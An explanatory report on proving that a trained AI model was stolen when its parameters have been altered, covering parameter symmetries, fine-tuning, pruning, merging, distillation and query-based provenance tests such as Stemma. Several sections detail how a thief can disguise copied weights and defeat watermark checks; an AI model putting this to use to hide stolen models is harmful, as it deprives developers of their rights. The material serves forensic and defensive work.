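# Proving that an AI model was stolen when its parameters have been changed

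## What a stolen model is and what has to be proved

Model theft is the taking or use of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model without permission from whoever has the right to control it. The thief mainly wants the model's parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers. Developers pay heavily to produce them. In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, for example, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) put the cost of training the language model GPT-3 at about 12 million dollars. Copying the finished list costs almost nothing. The thief can then change the numbers so that they no longer match the original, while the model performs as before. The party alleging theft (the claimant) therefore has to show that one model was copied from the other even though their numbers differ, and the accused developer can answer that it trained a similar model independently.

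### Parameters, architecture and training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It does this by arithmetic. The text becomes a set of numbers, and each layer of the model multiplies those numbers by parameters, combines the results and hands them to the next layer. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write the last step as

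p(next fragment) = Softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of numbers that the layers have computed from the text, W and b are parameters, and softmax is a function that turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. The earlier layers have their own parameters, and a large model has billions in total.

The architecture is the arrangement of layers and operations that uses the parameters. It determines how many parameters there are and where each one goes, but not their values. Rival developers often use the same architecture. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) found seven public models that had the exact layout of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B (32 layers, each passing on 4,096 numbers per word fragment) but had been trained separately. A shared architecture is therefore poor evidence of copying.

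Training sets the parameters' values. The developer usually starts with random numbers, then runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicted what came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. These last three steps are repeated a very large number of times. A second run from different random numbers ends with different values, even on the same data.

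Researchers define independence by a model's starting parameters. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) counts two models as independent if they began from separate random values, even if both were trained on the same data or one learned from the other's answers. A derived model starts from another model's parameters. The developer usually changes those parameters by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further.

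Calling a model "derived" or "independent" does not settle whether its developer did anything wrong. Developers often derive models from published ones with permission, and a developer can break a contract while building a model that counts as independent.

How much of this an outsider can check depends on access. An examiner with parameter access (white-box access) has the model's file and can read every number in it. An examiner with query access (black-box access) can only send the model inputs and read its answers, as a customer does. A claimant has parameter access to its own model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) assumes that the claimant often has only query access to the suspect model, the one it believes to be a copy, because the accused developer runs that model as an online service.

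The accused developer may also refuse to hand over the file. Yet the burden of proof generally lies with the rights holder, according to *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023). The rights holder therefore starts with less access to the evidence than the developer, and starts a case only if something has already made it suspicious.

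### Three routes to a copy

The most direct way to steal a model is to take its parameter file. An intruder can break into the developer's systems, or someone with legitimate access can pass the file on. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Within days Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. An employee of an early customer had leaked it (VentureBeat, *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*). Anyone who downloaded the file had Mistral's parameters, or at least a compressed version of them.

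Theft can also happen without a break-in, when the owner has published the parameters and someone ignores the licence terms. Many developers publish their parameters under licences, some of which forbid commercial use while others require credit to the original developer. Xu and colleagues give the example of Llama3-V, which an academic team released in 2024. The team had derived it from another group's published model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without proper attribution, and withdrew it after public scrutiny. In such cases too, the suspect model contains the claimant's parameters, usually after some fine-tuning.

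In distillation, the rival sends a large number of inputs to the claimant's model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that this gets around the defences American developers have built to protect their parameter files from theft, because the rival never needs the parameters. It also cites a report by the developer Anthropic that three Chinese companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

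In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused six companies of industrial-scale distillation and of violating the American providers' terms of use. The agencies also call distillation a legitimate and useful technique, and CNAS notes that developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The allegation therefore concerns how the companies got access and whether they broke terms they had agreed to.

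Of the three routes, only distillation copies no parameters. Thakur and Khoury tested this on small language models of about 30 million parameters, using a score that compares the internal structure of two models. A model scores 1 against itself, and unrelated models score close to 0. Models derived by fine-tuning, compression or the deletion of up to 70 per cent of the parameters all scored at least 0.855 against their source. Models distilled from that source, but trained from new random parameters, averaged 0.002, about the same as unrelated models (0.003).

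There were only three distilled models, and distillation had raised their agreement with the source by just 1.4 percentage points, so the experiment does not show what happens when a rival imitates a model very closely. But the result fits how distillation works, because no parameters pass from one model to the other, so comparing their parameters cannot reveal copying.

A claimant alleging distillation therefore needs other evidence, namely the suspect model's answers and the claimant's own records of who sent which requests from which accounts. A parameter comparison that finds no match is not a defence to that complaint.

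The routes can also be combined. *TokenPrint* (2026), a study of how far a model's outputs reveal its origin, includes models that the Chinese developer DeepSeek made by distilling its R1 model into existing public models. Comparing parameters traces such a model back to the public one, but its trained-in behaviour comes from R1, so either could correctly be named as its origin.

### Derivation, priority and permission

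An ownership dispute raises three questions that are easily confused: whether the suspect model derives from the claimant's model, which party had the model first, and whether the accused developer used it without permission. The following sections call these derivation, priority and permission, and distinguish them because each requires a different kind of evidence.

Suppose that a company called Alder sells a model that answers tax questions, and a new company called Birch begins to sell a very similar one. Alder sues. A neutral assessor examines both parameter files and finds beyond reasonable doubt that they are related. This does not yet prove that Birch stole the model, because the files could be related for other reasons. Alder may have published an earlier version under a licence that lets anyone build on it, and Birch may have done so. Both companies may have fine-tuned the same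 public model. Or Alder's model may be the stolen one, taken from Birch by an engineer who moved to Alder.

The assessor's finding is the same in each version of the story. If the two models might share a public ancestor, the finding doesn't even establish that one was derived from the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues list separate fine-tuning from a common ancestor as one way two models may fail to be independent, along with direct fine-tuning and splicing parts of one model into another. They test for independence, so a result against it could mean any of these.

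Thakur and Khoury state that their score is symmetric. Comparing Alder's model with Birch's gives the same number as comparing Birch's with Alder's, so the score cannot show which model was derived from the other. They add that such a score does not by itself prove ownership or wrongdoing. An assessor can rule out a shared public ancestor by obtaining that ancestor and comparing it with both models. Showing which model came first requires dated records. Whether the accused developer had permission depends on licences, contracts, how the developer obtained the file, and the legal category under which the claimant sues.

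The answers differed in the case of Miqu, which was derived from one company's model and leaked without another's permission. When he confirmed the leak, Mensch also said that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, which Meta had published. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues later confirmed from the parameters alone that Miqu derives from Llama 2-70B. An assessor who knew nothing else could firmly conclude that Miqu was derived from Meta's model. But comparing it with Llama 2 could not have revealed that the customer's employee had leaked Mistral's file without authorisation.

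Derivation also comes in degrees. In March 2026 the American company Cursor confirmed that its coding model Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the computing effort behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Composer 2 is still a derived model, but in a theft case, a court putting a value on what was taken would want to know the proportion as well as the fact of derivation.

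### Why the two obvious comparisons fail

The simplest way to compare two files is to compute a hash of each, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Matching hashes show that the files are identical, but a mismatch shows very little, because changing a single parameter is enough to cause it. Fine-tuning changes the hash, and so does quantisation, which stores every parameter at lower precision to save memory. The leaked Miqu file was a quantised version of a Mistral model, so its hash would not have matched that of the full-precision original, even though nobody had tried to disguise it. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin has better methods, some of which change the parameters without meaningfully changing any of the model's answers.

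The natural alternative is to compare the models' behaviour instead of their parameters, but models developed independently can also behave alike. Zhu, Li and colleagues observe that different models' predictions on ordinary inputs often converge, which is unsurprising when their developers train them for the same tasks on much the same material. Models can resemble each other even more closely without any copying of parameters. The Pythia models, a family of public models that *TokenPrint* includes as a test case, share their training data, its order and the training recipe, but no parameters. If two models both score 90 per cent on the same test, one may be a copy of the other, or they may have been developed independently.

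A file comparison misses nearly every altered copy, and a performance comparison casts suspicion on honest competitors. The methods in the following sections test for a trait that survives changes to the parameters and that independent models do not have. Traits that arise in training without anyone intending them are called fingerprints, and traits the developer adds deliberately to recognise the model later are called watermarks.

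### Measuring how often a test is wrong

To interpret the result of any such method, an assessor needs to know its error rate. The false positive rate is the share of independent models that a test marks as derived. The assessor estimates it by running the test on control models, whose history is known, and calculating the share of independent ones it flags.

The false positive rate matters more as the number of comparisons grows. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues tried their methods on 21 public models, which make 210 pairs, 141 of them independent. A test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent would wrongly flag about seven of the independent pairs. The same problem arises when a claimant quietly tests a hundred competitors and sues the one that comes up positive, so the assessor should ask how many models the claimant tested.

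A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the models were independent. A p-value of 0.001 means that independent models would look at least this much alike about once in a thousand comparisons. The p-value is not the probability that the suspect model is independent, and it doesn't show which model came first or whether the owner permitted copying.

A small p-value also requires many independent control models. In a case study of public models, Thakur and Khoury tested LLaMA-2-7B against three known relatives and the seven independent models with the same layout. Two of the relatives scored above 0.99 and the third scored 0.336, while no independent model scored above 0.0004. But under their ranking method, a suspect that outscores all n independent controls gets a p-value of 1/(n + 1), however large the gap, so seven controls give 1/8, or 0.125.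 Controls that share an ancestor do not count separately, so adding ten fine-tuned versions of one model would barely help. The controls must be unrelated models with the same architecture, and for many architectures nobody has trained enough of them.

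## How parameters can change while performance stays the same

Many different sets of parameters produce exactly the same answers, and many more produce answers that are almost as good. Someone with a copied model can therefore change its parameters in many ways with little or no loss of performance. Developers routinely make some of these changes for engineering reasons, while others have little use except as a disguise. An assessor needs to know how each change affects the parameters and which traits of the original it preserves.

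### Changes that leave every answer identical

A model with one input, x, and two hidden units (the small calculations inside a layer) is enough to show the problem. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming parameter and applies relu, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It then multiplies the result by an outgoing parameter, and the model adds the two results together. Take

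f(x) = 2·relu(x) + 3·relu(−x)

The incoming parameters are 1 and −1 and the outgoing ones are 2 and 3, so the file holds the list (1, −1, 2, 3).

Now swap the two units. The order of a sum makes no difference to its value, but the list becomes (−1, 1, 3, 2). Next, multiply the first unit's incoming parameter by 10 and divide its outgoing parameter by 10. Relu gives a result ten times as large for an input ten times as large, so the two changes cancel. The list is now (−10, 1, 0.3, 2), and the function is

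f(x) = 0.3·relu(−10x) + 2·relu(x)

At x = −4 the original gives 3 × 4 = 12 and the rewritten version gives 0.3 × 40 = 12. They agree at every other x too.

An examiner might compare the lists by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists point in the same direction. It equals 1 for identical lists and is usually close to 0 for long, unrelated ones. Multiplying these two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives −10 − 1 + 0.6 + 6 = −4.4. Dividing by the lists' magnitudes, about 3.87 and 10.25, gives −0.11, so the models look unrelated by this measure.

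Reordering units alone gives a thief a huge number of ways to change a model's parameters. A layer of 4,096 interchangeable units has 4,096! orderings (4,096 × 4,095 × ... × 1), or about 10^13,020. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues point out that units in one block of a language model can change places without affecting the other blocks, so the number of orderings for the whole model is the product of the numbers for each block. The thief needs only one ordering, picked at random. An examiner doesn't have to try the orderings one by one, because a better test pairs each unit with its closest counterpart.

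*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) identifies three places in a language model where such reordering works. The first is the attention calculation, which sets how much each word fragment draws on the others. The second is the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each fragment separately. The third is the numbers passed between layers, which must be reordered the same way in every component that reads or writes them. None of these changes requires retraining.

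Many real models use smoother functions than relu, for which the rescaling above is not exact. But models with gated layers, which Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues describe as widely used, can still be rescaled. These layers also have incoming parameters to which the model applies no such function, and those can be multiplied by 10 without changing the output if the outgoing ones are divided by 10.

*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists invertible matrices as a third way to alter parameters without affecting the output, alongside reordering and rescaling. It exploits places where a model multiplies two tables of parameters (matrices) directly. Only the product matters there, just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both give 24. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write out the case of two layers with no function between them.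 If W₁ and W₂ are the layers' parameters and g is any invertible matrix, then

(W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁) = W₂W₁

A function such as relu between the layers rules out most choices of g and leaves reordering and rescaling by positive numbers. Attention, however, multiplies two matrices directly. Within one attention head (a layer runs several in parallel), the scores depend on the matrices Q and K only through QKᵀ, where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. Replacing Q with QC and K with KC⁻ᵀ, for an invertible matrix C, leaves the scores unchanged because QCC⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ. Models that encode word order inside the attention calculation, such as the LLaMA family, allow fewer choices of C. An examiner could detect reordering by sorting both lists of parameters and finding the same values, but sorting doesn't help after mixing by C, which replaces each number with a blend of others.

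*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) tests both changes on OPT-1.3B, a public language model, by giving the original and altered models the same ten random word fragments and comparing the raw scores from which each model computes its probabilities. Reordering the whole model changed no score by more than 0.00008, although the changes to the Q parameters added up to about 2.7 million. Mixing the Q and K parameters of the first eight layers changed no score by more than 0.0003, although the changes to Q added up to 4.8 million. The differences in the scores come only from rounding.

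A thief can also add units without changing the model's output. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) calls these dummy neurons. In the small example, the thief could split 2·relu(x) into 0.5·relu(x) + 1.5·relu(x), or add 7·relu(x) and −7·relu(x), which cancel. The list of parameters is then longer, so an examiner must work out which entries correspond before calculating cosine similarity. Rescaling and shuffling make the extra units hard to pick out. Yan and colleagues used this approach to defeat the verification procedures of nine published watermarks, all of which relied on the suspect model keeping its original layout. Adding the units requires no training, but they use memory and computation whenever the model runs.

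After any of these changes the model computes the same function, so it keeps all its behaviour, including its mistakes and any mark the developer planted in its answers. Comparing the files number by number would therefore miss the copy, but querying it could still reveal it. Some quantities calculated from the parameters also stay the same, such as the product QKᵀ up to a reordering, and better parameter tests rely on them.

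A random reordering does not improve a model, so an accused developer might struggle to explain one. It would not prove concealment, however, because reordering can have other purposes. *REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025) describes a compression method that reorders units to line them up before averaging them.

### Changes that leave performance nearly the same

Fine-tuning is the most common alteration. It keeps the file's layout but shifts many or all of the parameters, though only slightly when the fine-tuning is light. Zhang and colleagues reproduce a similarity score that compares the direction of LLaMA-2-7B's full parameter list with those of models derived from it. Vicuna, trained on a further 370 million word fragments, scores 0.9985. CodeLlama, trained on a further 500 billion, scores 0.0105, which on its own would suggest an unrelated model. But WizardMath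 scores only 0.025 after 1.8 billion, so the amount of training alone does not predict when a plain comparison will fail.

Other traces last longer. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues could still connect the mathematics model Llemma to Llama 2 after further training on 750 billion word fragments, 37.5 per cent of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Broad abilities also tend to survive in a model's answers. Dai, Li and colleagues argue in *SEAL* (2025) that later training preserves a model's general behaviour but gradually removes anomalies, such as a secret phrase that triggers a fixed reply. They use this argument to support their own watermark, which they attach to facts that the model already gets right.

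Extensive changes to a model's parameters are not a sign of theft, because legitimate fine-tuning can also produce them. Cursor's Composer 2 is an example. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor took the 1.04 trillion parameters of Kimi K2.5 and trained them further, mostly on code. It then updated the full parameter set with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Cursor also added some layers that it trained from scratch, so parts of Composer 2 have no counterpart in Kimi K2.5. Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2.5, described the use as part of an authorised commercial partnership in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

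Quantisation, or storing the parameters at lower precision, changes much less. Going from a 16-bit format, which allows 65,536 values per parameter, to a 4-bit format, which allows 16, cuts the file to about a quarter of its size and keeps its layout. A position-by-position comparison still finds nearly the same numbers, and the model behaves much as before. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between two models in a way that exact rewriting hardly affects. By their measure, a 4-bit version of LLaMA-2-7B is 0.016 from the original and Meta's fine-tuned chat version is 0.82 from it, while none of the ten independent models they tested came closer than 34.

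Pruning removes parameters. The simplest form sets the smallest ones to zero. This leaves the layout intact, so a file comparison shows zeros in some places and the original values everywhere else. A developer can also delete whole units or layers, which changes the layout.

Lasby and colleagues tested a drastic version of this on two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks (experts) and a router picks a few of them for each word fragment. Kimi-K2 has 384 experts in such a layer and uses eight at a time. The researchers ran sample text through each model and scored every expert by the size of its output times the weight the router gave it, averaged over the times the router chose it. They then deleted the lowest-scoring quarter or half of the experts in each layer, without further training. The table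 gives the results in per cent.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder, complete | 25% of experts deleted | 50% deleted | Kimi-K2, complete | 25% of experts deleted | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.6 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 |
| Fixing bugs in real software | 54.0 | 54.0 | 52.2 | 55.4 | 58.0 | 57.6 |
| Using tools | 69.0 | 69.8 | 67.4 | 66.6 | 63.5 | 56.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 75.0 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 64.3 |

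Deleting half of a model's experts can leave its coding scores almost unchanged. The large models had only one run each, so differences of a point or two may be chance. Losses on other tasks are larger, with Kimi-K2 falling by 10 points on tool use and nearly 14 on multiple-choice questions. Which skills survive depends on which experts the developer keeps. When the researchers deleted the half of Qwen3-Coder's experts that the router used least often, its coding score fell from 63.6 to 1.0. When they used general web text instead of code to choose the experts, some of the pruned models could no longer write coherent answers.

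The remaining experts keep their original parameters. A comparison that lines up the two files from the beginning soon becomes misaligned, but one that searches expert by expert would find exact matches. Kimi-K2 had also been stored in 4 bits before the experiment, so one file can contain several of these changes.

Merging combines two or more models with the same layout, usually siblings that developers fine-tuned from one ancestor. The simplest method averages the parameters position by position. This works because siblings use corresponding positions for corresponding jobs. It fails in the two-unit example, where the positions don't correspond. Averaging (1, −1, 2, 3) with its rewritten twin (−10, 1, 0.3, 2) gives (−4.5, 0, 1.15, 2.5). The two originals agree on every input, but the averaged model differs from them on every input except zero. It outputs zero instead of 2x for every positive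 x, and 20.7 instead of 12 at x = −4.

Merging models derived from the same base can work very well. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) combined two 671-billion-parameter models that DeepSeek had derived from its V3 model. They took the experts from R1, which reasons at length before answering, and everything else from V3-0324, which answers more briefly. Without any training, the merged model performed about as well as R1 on their tests and wrote about 40 per cent less text. Comparing the merged model's files with either parent's gives a partial match, while comparing each component with both parents accounts for the whole model.

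A merged model's behaviour is also a mixture, and it can change abruptly as the proportions change. R1 writes a marker when it finishes reasoning and V3-0324 does not. When Klagges and colleagues averaged the two in varying proportions, models with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually wrote the marker and models with less generally did not. An examiner who relied on the marker alone could reach opposite conclusions about two nearly identical mixtures. A parent that contributes only a small share can also leave traces too faint to find, and Zhang and colleagues failed to recognise one merged model for this reason.

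Someone can also reuse a model's parameters in a different architecture. *FNF* (2026) calls this weight repackaging and cites two public models, SOLAR-10.7B and Mistral-11B, which reuse the parameters of the smaller Mistral-7B in an enlarged architecture. Most comparison methods cannot handle such a pair because they assume that the two models have the same structure. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues also studied StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which has a different design but takes some of its layers from Mistral-7B, and found the shared parts by testing components separately.

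Someone can also replace parts of a model with new ones that do the same job. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues did this to Vicuna one layer at a time. They replaced a layer's feed-forward part with a randomly initialised one twice as wide, then trained it for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old part's outputs. The new part shares no parameters with the old one, but the other layers are unchanged, and the researchers' test still connected the model to Llama 2.

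### What a better disguise costs

A thief who alters a stolen model avoids nearly all the computation needed to train one. Klagges and colleagues estimate that training takes between 10^13 and 10^15 arithmetic operations per 8-bit parameter, or at least 6.7 × 10^24 for a model with 671 billion parameters. Averaging two such models takes about three operations per parameter, and reordering the parameters of one takes a single pass through the file. The thief also avoids having to assemble training data and teach the model to follow instructions.

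According to Yan and colleagues, a rational thief's changes must cost less than training a model from scratch and must not clearly damage performance. Changes that keep the model's function exactly the same easily meet both conditions, but they also preserve certain relationships among the parameters. To remove those relationships, the thief has to alter the function, which puts performance at risk because the same parameters carry the model's abilities. Pruning takes no training, but Yan and colleagues note that deleting enough parameters to erase a watermark from them ruins the model. Fine-tuning can protect performance, but the thief needs suitable data and computing power.

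Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B specifically to change the traits by which their method recognises it. After nine steps, its performance had deteriorated badly, but its distance from the original was still below 17, and their method treats anything under 24 as related. They then tried to make it resemble an unrelated model, Qwen2.5-7B. They tracked the damage with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and counted anything above 60 as unacceptable. By the fifteenth step, perplexity had reached 4,071 on one standard collection of text, but the model was still only 6.1 from LLaMA-2-7B and 52.7 from Qwen2.5-7B.

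Those were short attacks on a single model, carried out by the researchers who designed the test, and a thief with more time and computing power might do better. But the more extra training a thief does, the less computing the theft saves. Cursor's further training took about three times as much computing as had gone into its base model, so a thief who trained a stolen model that much further would save only about a quarter of the total.

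Distillation into a new, randomly initialised model is the extreme case, because it copies no parameters. The new model learns the original's behaviour, mainly the skills that the chosen questions exercise. Dai and colleagues' reasoning suggests that the original's oddities are most likely to be lost. Yan and colleagues consider distillation demanding, since it takes substantial training and usually data from the right subject area.

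A model with "distilled" in its name may still have parameters derived from an existing model. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, started from existing public ones. Zhang and colleagues measured a distance of 3.4 between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, well within the range for related models. An assessor therefore has to find out what parameters the new model had before distillation began.

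## What similar behaviour does and does not show

A claimant with only query access has to use the suspect model's answers as evidence. Equal test scores are almost no evidence of copying, since rival developers use similar data and architectures and aim to do well on the same tests. Comparing individual answers is more informative, but only if the assessor knows how often unrelated models give the same answers.

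### How often unrelated models agree

Suppose that two models each answer 90 per cent of a set of four-choice questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. When both are wrong, they choose the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time. Their total agreement is

0.81 + 0.01 × 1/3 = 0.813

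or 81.3 per cent. A claimant could make that sound suspicious, but two models with these scores can't agree on less than 80 per cent of the questions, because each gets only a tenth of them wrong.

In practice errors are not independent, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Suppose that both models always get 80 per cent of the questions right and have an even chance on each of the others. Each still scores 90 per cent. On the hard questions, they are both right a quarter of the time and both wrong a quarter of the time, and when both are wrong they give the same answer a third of the time. Their agreement is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.25 + 0.25 × 1/3), or 86.7 per cent, without any copying.

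Some wrong options are also more tempting than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same option on questions both got wrong. On a public ranking with 71 models and 14,042 four-choice questions, the average was 60 per cent, against 33 per cent if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the average was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent at random. Using 60 per cent instead of a third in the example above raises total agreement to 88 per cent.

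Those averages include some pairs with a common developer or ancestor, but shared origins do not explain the whole effect. On the first ranking, having the same developer was associated with about 2 points more agreement on errors, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more. Competing models should therefore be expected to agree more on their errors as they become more accurate.

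Models from rival companies also make similar errors in forecasting and in answering legal questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

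Very high agreement can still be a good reason to investigate. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, or all but about four of some 3,000. Two Llama models known to be related agreed on 97 per cent of such questions. The researchers knew of no published link between the Google and Writer models. An undisclosed connection seems likelier than coincidence, but the answers can't show what the connection is.

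### Which shared behaviour is more telling

An answer that two models share is informative to the extent that independent models rarely give it. Scholars use similar reasoning to reconstruct how medieval manuscripts were copied. Two scribes who both write a word correctly may never have seen each other's work, but an odd error in both manuscripts suggests a common source. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, named their test for language models after this method, called stemmatics.

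Shared unusual word choices can be evidence that one model was derived from another for the same reason. Nearly every model will continue "To be or not to" with "be", so a match on that prompt is useless as evidence. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) looked for prompts on which known models most often gave different next word fragments. The most similar pair of separately listed base models in one of their collections gave the same next fragment 64 per cent of the time on random prompts and 16 per cent of the time on the selected ones. Selecting prompts this way let the researchers use 500 instead of the 3,000 they had previously needed.

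Comparing the probabilities that two models assign to each answer is more informative than comparing only the answers they choose. Two models may both choose option B, one with a probability of 0.51 and the other with 0.99. A copy whose parameters have been reordered or rescaled gives almost exactly the same probabilities as the original, and two separately trained models are unlikely to match that closely. Fine-tuning makes the match less close, so an assessor again needs to know how closely unrelated models match.

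When an online service returns only text, as many do, an examiner can estimate the model's probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared such estimates with a model's known probabilities. The rankings from the estimated and known probabilities had a correlation of 0.71 with one sample per prompt and 0.92 with sixteen.

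### Stemma, a test built on shared mistakes

Stemma needs the scores that the claimant's own model gives each possible answer, but only text from the suspect. In the main experiments, the researchers began with 3,000 questions from MMLU, a public set of four-option exam-style questions. They put each question to the claimant's model four times, rotating the options so that each appeared once under each letter, to guard against any tendency to favour a particular letter.

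The researchers kept a question only if the model chose the same wrong option in at least three of the four rotations and, on average, scored that option at least as high as its closest competitor. They also required an unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, to choose that option in fewer than half of the rotations. This last check matters because many models may give the same "wrong" answer to a question that is ambiguous or has an error in its answer key. From the remaining questions, they selected the 40 that best combined a clear preference for the wrong option with a low rate of the same mistake in the unrelated model.

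The suspect then answers these 40 questions in the same four rotations, after a short calibration to find a question format that it handles reliably. Its score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the mistakes of the claimant's model. An answer that names no valid option counts as a mismatch.

Careful selection of questions makes a large difference. The researchers used Qwen-2.5-7B as the claimant's model and compared its fine-tuned chat version with the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B. On 40 random questions, the chat version matched the original's preferred answer on 32 and the unrelated model on 21. On the selected questions, the chat version matched on 39 and the unrelated model on 10, which is about what guessing among four options would give.

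For the full test, Zhang, Safronov and Martin assembled 56 public models in seven groups. Each group contained a base model, its chat version and six other relatives, including fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions. The models had between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers tested each group's base and chat models against all the other models, which gave 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. With the threshold set to flag at most 1 per cent of the unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8 per cent). When 40 random questions replaced the selected ones, the detection rate was 14.3 per cent.

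The researchers also changed how the chat models ran without changing their parameters. They instructed a model to play Stephen Hawking, told it to reason step by step, or added retrieved documents to its input. The test detected 93.5 per cent of the related pairs in this second set, again flagging at most 1 per cent of unrelated pairs. It would therefore probably still detect a stolen model if the thief had only given it new instructions.

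The 1 per cent false positive rate is less reliable than one would expect from 672 comparisons. The researchers measured it on the same pairs they used to set the threshold, and the models came from only seven groups, which allow 21 pairings of unrelated groups. Three of those groups were Qwen models with similar training recipes, which made the test harder, but an assessor in a dispute would still need control models that resemble the particular suspect.

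The researchers also assumed that the accused developer had not tried to evade the test. Most of the questions come from a public set, so a thief could train the stolen model to answer that set differently. A private set would make this harder. Zhang, Safronov and Martin warn against using Stemma as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, because a false positive can cause legal and reputational harm. They recommend reading its scores together with licences, development records and other technical evidence.

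### Getting a p-value from queries

An assessor may want to know how often chance alone would produce a Stemma score as high as the suspect's. Nikolić and colleagues calculate p-values by comparing the suspect with control models. They send the same random prompts to every model and record the first word fragment of each answer. They test whether the claimant's model agrees with the suspect significantly more often than each control does, adjusting for the number of comparisons. They classify the suspect as derived from the claimant's model only if the difference is significant for every control.

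Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models with 3,000 prompts. They found 80 to 90 per cent of the related pairs, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs they flagged were related. Precision fell as the number of prompts rose, because the test began to pick up similarities between unrelated models. Suppose that the claimant's model agrees with the suspect on 70 per cent of prompts and the closest control on 65 per cent. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.05 with 500 prompts and about 0.00002 with 3,000, although the gap is the same. More prompts make it more certain that the gap is real, but they cannot show that copying caused it.

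Two independently trained models can agree more often than a model and its own fine-tuned version. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-1.4B that were trained separately, one on a large text collection and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two gave the same next fragment 79.8 per cent of the time. A fine-tuned version of the first model agreed with it 77.1 per cent of the time, and ten models from other families agreed with it between 49 and 65 per cent of the time. Nikolić and colleagues' method gave the two independent Pythia models a p-value of about 0.00001, which would normally count as strong evidence that one was derived from the other. The controls were too unlike the Pythia models to show how similar two independent models could be.

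A later paper, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), repeatedly shuffles the candidate source models' scores to test whether all the candidates are equally close to the suspect. A small p-value means that some candidates are closer than others, and shared training data may again explain the difference.

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the need for comparable controls by using the random order of the claimant's training data. Developers commonly shuffle the data before training, and a model tends to assign slightly higher probabilities to passages from late in training than to passages from early in training. The claimant checks whether the suspect also tends to assign higher probabilities to the later passages. If the suspect has no connection with the claimant's training run, the order should make no difference. A second model, known to be independent, can help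 by showing which passages are easier to predict, but the p-value is valid without it.

The effect is tiny, so the test needs many passages. The test statistic is roughly the correlation multiplied by the square root of the number of passages. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages gives a statistic of 1 and a p-value of about 0.16. Over a million passages, the same correlation gives a statistic of 10 and a p-value of about 10^−23. In tests on 41 models that others had fine-tuned from the Pythia and OLMo families, the p-value was at most 10^−8 in all but six cases. Six models that had not trained on the Pythia data in the tested orders all had p-values above 0.1. The two Pythia-1.4B models whose answers had made them look related gave p-values of 0.15 and 0.96 when tested against each other's training order.

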